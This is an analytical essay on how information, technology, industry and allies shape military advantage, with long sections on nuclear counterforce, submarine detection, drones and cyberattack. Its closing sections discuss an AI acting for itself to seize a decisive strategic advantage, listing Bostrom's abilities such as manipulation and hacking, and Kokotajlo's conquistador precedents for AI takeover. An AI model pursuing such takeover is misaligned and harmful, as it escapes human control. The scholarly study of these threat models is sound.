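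Strategists disagree about how much it matters if a few missiles survive a strike. Most academics, according to Winter-Levy, think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the other 10 percent would devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. On that view, even a partly successful strike has value, and being able to carry one out makes American threats more credible. But a decisive advantage would let a state impose its aims whatever its opponent did, and a state that expects to lose two cities can't do that, even with a very good counterforce strike.

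### When one failure exposes every launcher

The 8 percent figure is correct only if finding one launcher doesn't help the attacker find the next. Suppose instead that the attacker has broken into the network through which all 50 launchers report their positions, and has a 95 percent chance of still having access on the day of the attack. The attacker destroys all 50 launchers if the access works and none if it doesn't. Each launcher still has a 95 percent chance of being destroyed, but the chance of destroying them all rises from 8 percent to 95 percent.

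A shared weakness can therefore help an attacker far more than a better camera. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that accurate weapons and new sensors threaten command networks even more than they threaten nuclear weapons themselves. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken a rival's command system, and also the hardest to assess. Defenders can reduce the danger by running several networks with different software and frequencies, so that one break-in doesn't expose them all.

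The attacker's uncertainty about its own estimate, however, strengthens deterrence. If the defender has discovered the break-in, it can report false positions, and all 50 launchers will survive. An attacker that sees a one in five chance of this must lower its estimate of success from 95 percent to 76 percent. It can't resolve the doubt with a rehearsal, because a test on the real network might look like the start of a war. It also needs to know how many launchers exist. If there are 52 and it knows about 50, destroying every launcher on its list leaves two.

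Cutting off the enemy's leaders from their forces may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter of instructions from the prime minister, which the captain opens if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

### Lieber and Press's case for the finders

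The political scientists Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology is eroding the protection that hardening and concealment give nuclear weapons. According to their summary for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead launched from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017.

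The gain came mostly from accuracy. A warhead's destructive radius grows with the cube root of its explosive power, so halving its miss distance lets an attacker use a warhead one eighth as powerful. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, adds that accurate warheads can destroy silos by exploding in the air, which produces much less fallout than exploding on the ground. A leader might find such an attack easier to order.

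Press also estimates that two warheads from American land-based missiles now have a 96 percent chance of destroying a Russian silo, up from 79 percent in 1985. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, 400 warheads fired at 200 silos would leave eight intact on average. Planners used to avoid sending a third warhead because the earlier explosions could destroy it, but Press says better accuracy has greatly reduced that problem. A third warhead per silo would leave fewer than two intact on average.

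Press says hidden weapons could be found with the help of drones that watch a site for long periods, ground sensors that detect vibrations from passing vehicles, and AI that picks out faint patterns in the data. He objects to critics who assess each sensor separately and find it inadequate, because he says forces searching for these weapons use many sensors together and spend years of peacetime learning an enemy's routes, habits and radio routines. He writes that in some periods of the Cold War, the United States was trailing every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and that the Soviet Union often did not know how exposed it was.

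This last point matters for any claim about information, because a secret advantage gives the other side no reason to adapt. But Press does not conclude that deterrence is over, because he thinks a country can still build a force that would survive if it combines different kinds of weapons, some mobile and some hardened, so that an attacker has to solve several problems at once.

### Finding a missile on a truck

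In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers. The coalition controlled the air and sent aircraft to hunt the launchers night after night. Pilots reported destroying many, but a postwar survey commissioned by the US Air Force could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Many of the reported kills were probably decoys or other vehicles, such as tanker trucks.

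Lieber and Press reply that the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and sends data to commanders much faster. The 2026 war with Iran suggests that its ability to find weapons has improved but is far from perfect, since Iran reportedly kept about half its missile-launching capability after 38 days of bombing. A disarming nuclear strike would have to succeed within minutes or hours.

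Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get over land about 30 percent of the time, according to Fetter and Sankaran's *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (2024). Fetter and Sankaran used weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases to calculate that a satellite camera could have seen all four at once for only 64 hours in 2021.

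Radar satellites can see at night and through cloud, but they used to cost too much. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that watching a given area 75 percent of the time, in enough detail to show objects a metre across, would take 88 of them at about $1 billion each. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Each covers only about a hundredth as much ground as the satellites in the 2007 study, but Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

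An attacker could see a launcher without recognising it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a nuclear missile that would travel in what looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Even the sharpest satellite image could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real ones on Soviet roads. Fetter and Sankaran add that a country could deploy hundreds of cheap decoy transmitters for each real one. Geist and Blumenthal's fog-of-war machines would be suited to this. The country might also keep its best tricks for wartime. An attacker planning a nuclear first strike would then have had no practice against them, whereas the armies in Ukraine can study each other's tricks and respond.

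Disguise has limits because a mobile missile travels with guards in their own vehicles, and most countries keep the warhead with a separate crew, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016). These people have to communicate, so an enemy has more signals to intercept as well as more vehicles to follow.

The attacker also has to hit a moving target. A land-based missile takes up to 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could go anywhere within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys every launcher within three kilometres (an invented figure), covering the whole area takes at least 100 warheads. If the missile arrives in ten minutes, about a dozen are enough. The attacker also needs fewer if the launcher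 has to stay on roads or if AI can predict where it will hide, but doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the area.

A missile that could receive new instructions in flight would avoid this problem. But Press says the United States generally doesn't let its nuclear weapons depend on outside signals, because an enemy could block the signals or use them to corrupt the weapons.

### Finding a submarine

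Seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic signals, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Only low-pitched sound travels far underwater, the ocean distorts it, and growing ship traffic adds noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided. According to Winter-Levy, a single missile submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so failing to find even one submarine would be catastrophic for an attacker.

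Some analysts expect new sensors to solve the problem of finding missile submarines. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* warns that thousands of AI-guided vessels could eventually leave these submarines exposed. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes a dense network of satellites that would use radar to look for the wake a submarine leaves on the surface and lasers to search the top 200 metres of water in clear weather. Underwater drones would follow whatever the satellites found.

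Physics makes submarines hard to detect. Fetter and Sankaran write that a fast, shallow submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable waves. *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'* (Sanchez 2026), published in *International Security* in August, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. It found that the only improvement in detection comes from applying AI to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, and that this improvement is incremental. In a seminar summary, Sanchez said that detection from space or by laser would need advances far beyond what appears plausible in the foreseeable future.

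Press's advice to judge sensors together is sound, but it helps less for finding submarines than for finding targets on land. Combining several weak signals can reveal a target, but a radar that detects no trace of a slow, deep submarine adds nothing to the sonar data. However, Sanchez worked from unclassified research, and navies keep their best results secret.

Cote (2019) stresses that the answer also depends on who is looking for whose submarines. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, while American ones could sail directly into the open ocean. Russia and China now keep their missile submarines in "bastions", defended waters near home. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, says these bastions remain central to both countries' strategies. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick,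 2025) notes that underwater sensors and drones can also protect a submarine by detecting whatever is hunting it.

### Stopping the missiles that survive

Missile defence could make up for an incomplete search. Suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of the 50 launchers, and its defences stop four out of five missiles fired by the survivors. If each launcher has one missile with one warhead, the chance that a given launcher hits the attacker falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, and the chance that nothing gets through rises from 8 percent to 61 percent. Press thinks more sensitive radars are making it possible for defences to "mop up" a few survivors. These radars let a defender fire an interceptor at a missile, check whether it hit, and fire again if it missed.

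The same defence would let through 40 of the 200 warheads from one surviving submarine. Missiles can also release decoys that cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. A state whose missiles could no longer get through might still smuggle in a bomb or send one by underwater drone.

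A defender can also fire before the attack arrives, under a policy called launch on warning, by retaliating as soon as its satellites and radars detect incoming missiles. So an attacker that knows the position of every silo may still hit empty ones. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could counter this by using missiles with shorter flight times and by delaying the defender's decision with AI-assisted hacking, though he thinks hackers probably couldn't disable a warning system outright.

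### What if one side's AI races ahead?

Pimpale argues that AI could end mutual deterrence by making a disarming strike affordable. In his view, such a strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, the defender runs out of money first. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten for the leading country. That country could then afford huge numbers of satellites and interceptors while its rival still paid the old prices.

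Pimpale's numbers don't quite support this. In his example, the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold reduction would only make it as expensive as the missile, before allowing for decoys and misses. He also uses the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 31 to 51 percent of their money on production and launches and the rest on research and administration. If AI did all the research and administration for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, it would also have to eliminate about 70 to 80 percent of production and launch costs, which include materials and the wages of welders and technicians. Pimpale notes that some production and launch work is also white-collar, and he doesn't count on better robots, which could cut costs further.

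A rival would also see thousands of satellites going up and could build more missiles or sabotage the leader's AI before the network was ready. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think a less visible change could be more dangerous. If AI suddenly let the United States learn much more from data it already collects, Moscow and Beijing would see no change and would not know they had to adapt. The advantage would then come purely from information. The Soviet Union failed to realise how well the Americans were tracking its submarines, which shows that a rival can miss this kind of advantage.

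Even so, a president would have to trust that an AI had found every weapon, and risk the country's cities on a plan that had never been tested as a whole. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect armed forces to take much longer to test and adopt such a system than engineers take to build it. They also note that when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union. Leaders have reason to hesitate, but a desperate leader in a crisis might accept odds that would look insane in peacetime.

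### How finding weapons can make the finder less safe

A state that fears losing its nuclear weapons may act before it knows whether the enemy can destroy them. It may spread out its launchers and drive them faster, let junior officers decide when to fire, or adopt launch on warning. Each of these makes a disarming strike harder but an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. The state may also build more warheads, which would leave the enemy with more weapons to find and a greater threat to face.

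Suppose that in a crisis there is a 1 percent chance of a real attack and a 2 percent chance that the warning system raises a false alarm. When the alarm sounds, there is only about a one in three chance that it is real. A government with safe submarines can wait to find out, but one that expects to lose everything may fire at once, and two times out of three it would be starting a nuclear war by mistake. Even if the side that found the weapons never planned to attack, it now faces a 2 percent chance of a nuclear strike in every such crisis.

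Partial knowledge puts pressure on the state that has it, too. Fetter and Sankaran warn that a state that sees its enemy preparing to move launchers out of their bases, or submarines out of port, might feel it has to strike before they disappear. The enemy may be moving them only because it feels exposed. This is Fearon's problem of a fading advantage, except that the state has only hours to act.

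Evidence on how people would behave is limited. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two crisis games from 2023 in which 29 experienced national security professionals responded to a nuclear-armed rival. The organisers told some players, chosen at random, how advanced the rival's AI was and left the others uncertain. Having this information made no statistically significant difference to the players' strategy in the opening round, and both groups combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure.

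The result is mildly reassuring, but 29 players are too few to rule out even a fairly large effect. Both states in the game had second-strike forces, so the game also did not test what players would do if they thought they were about to lose those forces. CSIS itself warns that attacking a rival's networks could blind the rival and trigger an automatic system like Dead Hand.

### Large arsenals and small ones

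The United States, Russia and China are the hardest countries to disarm. The United States has silos, bombers and quiet submarines with open access to two oceans. Russia has silos, submarines and mobile launchers, and many more warheads than China. Press notes that China for years accepted an arsenal that an enemy might have been able to destroy, but has since begun to build one it could reliably retaliate with. For these three countries, the public evidence suggests that AI will make some weapons easier to find without making a disarming strike reliable. Press thinks even Russia and China may not know how safe their forces are.

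Arsenals can also become vulnerable by shrinking. In the table, if an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, cutting the arsenal from 200 launchers to 50 raises the chance of destroying them all from 13 percent to 61 percent. Treaties used to offset this by cutting the attacker's warheads too, but Lieber and Press argue that conventional weapons, which nuclear treaties don't limit, can now destroy some of the launchers. They expect the gap between strong and weak nuclear powers to widen.

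Britain has a small number of nuclear weapons, all on submarines that are very hard to find at sea. It aims to keep at least one submarine at sea at all times. Those in port are easy to find, so when only one is at sea, the deterrent is secure only as long as no enemy can trail it.

North Korea is more exposed because its launchers have only a small territory to hide in and the United States is building missile defences with it in mind. Even so, if it had only ten launchers and the United States had a 95 percent chance of destroying each, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one survived. A 2022 North Korean law also orders an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system. If the armed forces carry out that order, an attack that kills Kim Jong Un but misses one launcher could cause the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

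## How does information compare with other sources of advantage?

Most governments are short of several things at once, unlike an attacker that lacks only the positions of its rival's nuclear weapons. The money for a surveillance satellite could instead buy drones, factories, training or help for an ally. The best choice depends on how soon each option would help, how long the benefit would last and what the opponent could do to counter it.

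The entries in this table are rough judgments, based mainly on wars between states since 1900.

| Source of advantage | Time needed to gain it | How long it lasts | How an opponent can copy or counter it | What information adds to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the opponent | Hours for a drone's pictures, years for a spy network | Minutes for a tank's position, decades for a runway's | Move, hide, deceive or change codes | – |
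| Numbers | Months to years | Until losses outrun replacements | Build as many, or catch them in parts | A smaller force can pick where to fight |
| Industrial output | Years to decades | Decades | Blockade and bombing | Targets for bombing, but no replacement for lost weapons |
| Superior technology | Years | Years, sometimes only months | Copying, theft or new tactics | Stolen designs, and knowledge of where to use the weapons |
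| Organisation and skill | Years | As long as the force keeps training | Slow to copy, even from published manuals | More to act on, if the force can act quickly |
| Allies | Days to years | While interests agree | Threats or a better offer | Knowledge of whom to approach |
| Economic growth | Decades | Decades | Sanctions, or faster growth | Little, apart from stolen technology |

Information is often the quickest of these to gain and the quickest to lose.

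### Can 950 drones beat 300 better ones?

AI may make it cheaper to field large forces. Burdette and six colleagues, who also expected hiders to do well, argue in their RAND study that large numbers of expendable uncrewed aircraft could become a better buy than a few expensive ones, at least for some missions. ScienceBlog reports their example, in which 300 very lethal autonomous fighters lose to 950 cheaper drones.

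Lanchester's square law explains the result. If each fighter is nine times as deadly as a drone, 300 fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and 950 drones have a strength of 950², or 902,500. The survivor formula in *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* gives the number of drones left as the square root of the difference, about 304. With 900 drones, the two sides would wipe each other out.

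ScienceBlog describes each fighter as killing nine enemies for every loss, which can't be right for this battle. Under the square law, the fighters would achieve that ratio only against equal numbers. Outnumbered by more than three to one, they would start by killing fewer than three drones for each fighter lost. If they killed nine drones for every loss throughout, they would destroy all 950 drones and lose about 106 fighters.

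The drones therefore win only if nearly all of them can find a fighter and shoot at it at the same time. With the exponent of about 0.7 that MacKay cites for past battles, numbers would matter much less, and the side with drones would need about 23 times as many aircraft as its opponent, or nearly 7,000 drones. Air combat may follow a different rule, but much of the case for large numbers of cheap drones depends on the assumption that nearly all of them can fire at once.

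RAND's nine-to-one ratio comes from 1945, when it was roughly the advantage in lethality of Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, over the American P-51D Mustang. The square law implies that Mustangs could overcome this advantage by outnumbering the jets three to one. RAND suggests that no side is likely to get a much bigger edge in quality over a sophisticated opponent. Allied pilots also learned to attack the jets during take-off and landing, when the jets were slow. To do this, they needed to know the locations of the airfields, which couldn't be moved.

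Good information could reverse RAND's result. If the fighters' commander learns that the drones will arrive in two equal groups and can fight one group before the other appears, the fighters win both battles and have about 200 aircraft left. But the drone side could cancel the value of that information by adding roughly 320 drones, because a total of about 1,270 would win even if they fought in two separate halves.

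Whether that is a good answer depends on the price of a drone. ScienceBlog reports that a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20. If the 300 better fighters cost as much as J-20s, 1,270 drones would cost as much as about 270 of them. The side with more aircraft would then overcome the other side's advantages in both quality and information, on a smaller budget. If the price of a drone doubled, even the original 950 would cost more than the 300 fighters.

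Aircraft prices tend to rise. Norman Augustine, an American aerospace executive, joked that on past trends the whole US defence budget would buy just one aircraft in 2054. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* describes autonomous aircraft as a potentially cheaper alternative to crewed fighters, but cites an earlier low-cost programme as a warning that they may end up costing more than expected.

A large fleet of cheap drones also gives a commander many cameras. If a drone is shot down, the commander at least learns that something in that area can shoot down drones, so buying more drones may be one way to get more information.

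### Why factories count for more as a war goes on

A numerical advantage lasts only as long as a side can replace its losses. In 1944 the United States built about 96,000 military aircraft and Japan about 28,000, so Japan could not have won the war by shooting down two American aircraft for each one it lost.

Suppose a well-informed army destroys three enemy drones for each one it loses. It builds 500 a month and loses 500, so its fleet stays the same size. The enemy loses 1,500 a month but builds 2,000, so its fleet still grows by 500 a month. If its own losses stayed the same, the informed army would have to destroy four drones for each one it lost just to stop that growth. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) therefore judges military AI by whether it lowers the cost of damaging the opponent's most valuable equipment, and argues that cheap sensing and targeting systems may do this better than the most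 advanced models.

Information can help an actor attack its adversary's factories. In 1943 American bombers hit the German ball-bearing works at Schweinfurt, whose location was well known, and lost many aircraft. Germany had stocks of bearings and dispersed its production, and its arms output kept rising. The attacks on synthetic-fuel plants in 1944 did far more damage, and decrypted German messages helped the Allies by showing how badly the fuel shortage hurt Germany. Knowing where a factory stood was less useful than knowing which product Germany couldn't do without. The Allies still needed thousands of bombers to use that knowledge.

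Layton, a fellow at Griffith University in Australia, cites a 2025 RAND study on the lessons China has drawn from the war in Ukraine. The study considers a war that favours China because American industry could not replace combat losses quickly, so the American lead in technology would shrink as the fighting went on. The small drones that armies use in huge numbers rely on parts from the hobby market, which a Chinese company dominates.

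Unlike an industrial advantage, an information advantage tends to shrink as a war goes on. An attacker can spend years of peace building its target list, and the list is most useful on the first morning of the war, as it was in Iran. After that, the opponent moves, hides and changes its codes. A side with more information but less industry therefore has reason to seek a short war, and it is in trouble if the opponent survives the opening attacks. About ten weeks were enough against Hezbollah in 2024, but Iran was still refusing terms after nine months.

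### Why did Iraq lose so badly in 1991?

People often cite the Gulf War to show what technology and information can do. The coalition defeated one of the world's largest armies and lost only a few hundred soldiers. In a 1996 article, "Victory Misplaced", the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that superior technology alone could not explain this, and that the result also depended on serious Iraqi mistakes and coalition troops skilled enough to exploit them.

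His main evidence was the Battle of 73 Easting, fought in a sandstorm on 26 February 1991. American armoured cavalry ran into part of Iraq's Republican Guard and quickly destroyed dozens of vehicles with very few losses. Thermal sights let the American gunners see Iraqi tanks whose crews could not see them. But many of the Iraqi crews had put their tanks behind heaps of loose sand, when they should have dug them into the ground. The sand didn't stop tank rounds, and it showed the gunners where to aim. The Iraqis had also failed to post enough guards in front of their main position, so their crews had little warning.

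Researchers had rebuilt the battle in a detailed computer simulation, which let them change one thing at a time. When they took away the thermal sights or corrected the Iraqi mistakes, American losses rose sharply. Biddle concluded that technology and skill had each made the other more effective. His conclusion depends on the simulation's assumptions, and other scholars disputed it. Daryl Press thought that the difference in skill mattered more than the way it combined with technology. US Marines in old M60 tanks without thermal sights also beat Iraqi units with few losses, which suggests that having the best equipment does not by itself explain the American success.

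McMaster, who later attacked the assumption of dominant knowledge, commanded one of the cavalry troops at 73 Easting. His crews did not know exactly where the Iraqi position was until their tanks came over a low rise and found it at close range. They won because they fired first and kept moving, so in this case skill made up for missing information.

Biddle widened the argument in his 2004 book *Military Power*. He held that since 1918 the main cause of success on land has been force employment, meaning how an army uses its troops and weapons. Armies that master what he calls the modern system use cover, spread out, suppress the enemy's fire while they move, and keep reserves in depth. Much of this makes an army hard to find and hit, which denies information to its opponent. When an army does it badly, as Iraq's did, its opponent's sensors look better than they are.

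Any general can read about the modern system, but it is hard to copy because lieutenants who can use the ground and act without orders take years to train, and some rulers don't want officers like that. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), from the American technology-policy organisation SCSP, instead emphasises how quickly a force adapts. It claims that an army which can change its equipment and tactics overnight "will crush" one that waits years for new equipment. The war in Ukraine suggests a weaker conclusion, since both armies have learned to adapt quickly and neither has crushed the other.

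### Should headquarters or the front decide?

AI could change who decides how to act on information. Burdette and colleagues think armies will keep mission command, in which senior officers set the aim and local units choose how to achieve it, rather than have a single system at headquarters direct every unit or let swarms of machines decide for themselves.

The argument for local decisions is that command is limited less by how clever commanders are than by what each of them knows. Suppose a platoon can see that a bridge is down, while headquarters can see enemy reserves 20 kilometres away. Even a brilliant planner at headquarters would still send the platoon to the bridge, and even a brilliant platoon leader would still be surprised by the reserves. If a radio link instantly carried everything both of them could see, one AI could use both facts. The argument is therefore strongest where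 the enemy can jam the link, and weaker for systems such as a missile-defence network with protected cables.

An army can't simply choose mission command either. It requires the highest standards of readiness and proficiency in each unit, according to *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, a US Army War College publication. The defenders of Crete would have gained more from training and radios than from another decrypted message.

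### Large economies and rich ones

Over decades, money can buy nearly everything in the table, but the total size of an economy is a poor guide to power. In "The Power of Nations" (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley argued that analysts should count net resources, or what a country has left after feeding, policing and protecting its people. He estimated these roughly by multiplying gross domestic product by gross domestic product per person.

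Suppose one country has a billion people who each produce $2,000 a year, and another has 50 million who each produce $40,000. Both economies produce $2 trillion a year, but on Beckley's measure the richer country is 20 times as powerful, because the poorer one consumes most of its output to keep its people alive. The measure fits nineteenth-century history, when China had one of the largest economies in the world and lost repeatedly to Britain, which had far fewer people. Beckley found that his measure also predicted the winners of wars and disputes better than gross measures did.

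Net resources predict the outcomes of wars only on average. The United States had far more of them than North Vietnam and lost. The measure also leaves out what each side knew about the other. Information may still matter, because rich countries can afford better sensors and analysts, which may be part of why they win. But if a formula based on wealth alone predicts outcomes well, better information probably doesn't often let a poorer country beat a richer one.

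Faster economic growth takes decades to produce a large advantage, but it can change which countries are most powerful. An economy that grows by 5 percent a year needs about 24 years to double in size relative to one that grows by 2 percent. In *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 talk, Scharre recalls that Russia had Europe's most powerful economy at the start of the industrial revolution because of its size, and that Britain and Germany had overtaken it by 1900. Better intelligence on the British army could not have prevented this, although intelligence on British factories might have helped.

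### What allies bring

A government can gain or lose an ally in days. Italy surrendered to the Allies in September 1943 and declared war on Germany, its former partner, in October. Allies bring troops and factories, and often information that a government couldn't buy in time. In July 1939 Polish codebreakers showed British and French colleagues how they had broken the German Enigma machine, which saved Bletchley Park a great deal of work.

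Advanced AI also depends on allies. Matan Chorev, who directs research on emerging risks at RAND, says in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* that the United States and China will find it harder than they hoped to turn a lead in AI into geopolitical dominance, because both will still need other countries' resources, parts and markets. He expects smaller powers to fall further behind, since none of them has all the chips, money, talent and energy that frontier AI requires. Scharre adds that America's alliance network dominates the supply of AI hardware. A country that alienates its suppliers could lose more computing power than it could make up for through spying.

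### Why a data lead is worth something only in its own task

CSET's *Messier than Oil* argues that data is less interchangeable than oil, because a dataset is useful mainly for training models on tasks like the one it came from. A country with more data will therefore not necessarily have better AI for every purpose, and comparing the total data of China and the United States is misleading. The advantage in a given application goes to the country that first has the relevant data stored, cleaned, labelled and ready for training.

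Commercial data transfers poorly to war. *The Geopolitics of Data* gives the example of a self-driving tank, which would learn nothing about crossing a field of shell holes from the traffic records of civilian cars. Scharre makes the same point about China, which has half of the world's one billion surveillance cameras. Chinese companies can use the footage to train better face recognition, but pictures of faces don't help train an AI fighter pilot.

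Real data may also matter less when simulation can replace it. Scharre reports that the self-driving company Waymo had covered more than 10 million driverless miles on roads and 20 billion in simulation, about 2,000 times as many. CSET was unsure how well such methods would suit military needs. They should work better for simulating a missile's flight, which follows known physics, than an enemy commander's habits.

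Language models have weakened CSET's conclusion somewhat. They learn from general text and can then help with tasks they weren't trained for, including much of the reading in an intelligence service. But they still need facts about the particular opponent, just as analysts do. An archive on Russian radars is little help in understanding Chinese ones, so a state that faces several opponents needs an archive on each, while a good pilot or a spare factory is useful against all of them.

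### Stealing a capability

Some information, such as stolen technology, keeps its value because it is a capability in itself. "Industrial Espionage and Productivity" (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) measured what stolen technology was worth to East Germany. It used the foreign intelligence service's records of informants' reports from 1970 to 1989 to compare branches of industry that received more stolen information with branches that received less. The productivity gap with West Germany narrowed in the branches that received more.

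A relatively small number of high-quality reports produced most of East Germany's gain from spying. The gain was largest in the industries that were already closest to the West German level, presumably because their engineers could understand and build what the spies sent home. Both findings are evidence against simply collecting as much information as possible. Even with this gain, East Germany remained far less productive than West Germany.

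A state may now be able to copy some capabilities without a spy. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) points out that the Pentagon's AI rests on models that their makers also release to the public. A rival can put many questions to such a model and train its own on the answers. This method, called distillation, doesn't require breaking into any military network. The copy won't include secret military data or the routines that soldiers have built around the model. Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, also questions the assumption that breakthroughs in American laboratories become lasting and exclusive military advantages. It notes that rivals took years or decades to reproduce discoveries in earlier technology races.

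### Will cyberattacks stay small?

Breaking into an opponent's computers can both provide information and do direct damage. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, reviewed the arguments about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Many scholars hold that cyberattacks have done only small, reversible damage, and their limited role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine gives this view some support. Lohn adds that it may undervalue cyber operations as a steady source of information.

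Using access to a network for spying conflicts with using it for sabotage. An intruder who reads a ministry's messages wants to stay unnoticed for years, but shutting down the ministry's network would prompt it to look for how the intruder got in. A government with good access often has more to gain by continuing to read.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) explains why cyber weapons have rarely had broad and lasting effects. Attackers could not predict with confidence what an operation would do, complicated secrecy rules hindered them, and they had too few experts to mount sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer expects AI agents to change this, mainly by relieving the shortage of experts.

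That shortage has eased since Lohn wrote, because AI agents have become much better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported. Past failures are therefore now weaker evidence that cyberattacks must stay small. But more intrusions don't automatically produce a lasting effect, because an attacker may still misjudge what disabling a system will do, and the victim can often repair the damage.

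No publicly known cyber operation has yet decided a war, and defenders can use the same AI agents as attackers. Lohn thinks cybersecurity is too varied for AI to favour attack or defence everywhere, and he lists 44 ways AI might affect the balance. Burdette and colleagues are more hopeful for defenders in the long run, because AI that writes better code would leave fewer weaknesses to find. They also warn that an attacker who took over a defender's AI security system could reach everything it protects.

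### What if the actor is itself an AI?

In CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (September 2026), Lohn argues that a government needs two further steps to turn a lead in AI into victory. The AI must provide a specific advantage over a competitor, and someone needs a plan for turning that advantage into a win despite the competitor's countermeasures. He expects AI to be decisive in a limited number of cases, because shortages of other things will hold it back and the lead may be too small and brief. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre also distinguish the race to invent AI from the races to adopt it in security organisations and the economy.

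An AI acting on its own behalf might avoid some of these delays, since it wouldn't have to persuade an army to adopt it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed six abilities that could help such a system gain a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a lead large enough for world domination. He called them "superpowers", meaning that the system would be far better at these tasks than all of human civilisation.

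| Ability | Does it depend on data about opponents? |
|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | Hardly |
| Strategy | Heavily |
| Social manipulation | Partly |
| Hacking | Heavily |
| Technology research | Hardly |
| Economic productivity | Hardly |

The right-hand column is not Bostrom's. Social manipulation depends only partly on such data. Personal details added little in the persuasion experiments, but they might still help an AI choose its targets. Bostrom thought that an AI with only some of these abilities could use them to acquire the others. Self-improvement is especially important in his account because a system that becomes more intelligent should get better at all six.

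*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the hope, or fear, that the first actor to build a superintelligence could forcibly stop every other AI programme and so make its lead permanent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the lead would probably be too small for this. Rivals are likely to be just a step behind, although an AI of the distant future might well dominate a rival that had only today's systems. Rivals may also sabotage the leader's work or steal it, since AI companies are poorly protected.

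Suppose AI doubles the quality of a country's forces every year, and a rival follows one year behind. The leader's forces are always twice as good, however advanced they become. Under the square law, the rival could make up for this by having 41 percent more units than the leader. The lead becomes decisive only if progress speeds up so much that a year's lead far more than doubles quality, or if the leader strikes when the rival can't field the extra units.

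### Cortés and Pizarro

In a 2020 essay, "Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover", AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo challenged the idea that a conqueror must start with great resources. He pointed out that small groups of Europeans conquered huge regions within a few years. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and brought down the Aztec empire in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with fewer than 200.

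Kokotajlo thinks Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso had better technology than the people they conquered, but not by enough to explain their conquests. He attributes much of their success to experience and to skill in diplomacy and strategy. He also notes that they had very little data about the places they conquered. If he is right, an AI might not need vast amounts of data on humanity, or a large share of the world's wealth, to take over.

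Historians would object that the 500 Spaniards did not win alone. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), stressed disease and the divisions among native peoples. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor within months. Tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other native states fought alongside the Spaniards in the final siege of the Aztec capital. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, and his sons had just fought a civil war over the succession.

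Kokotajlo has answers to some of these objections. Winning allies is the sort of diplomacy he had in mind. Cortés had taken Moctezuma prisoner before the smallpox arrived, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal without help from disease. When readers pressed him on disease, Kokotajlo added that his conclusion may hold only in times of chaos and disruption, which is a large concession because an AI can't count on a plague. The Tlaxcalans, moreover, were already at war with the Aztecs and may have thought they were using Cortés.

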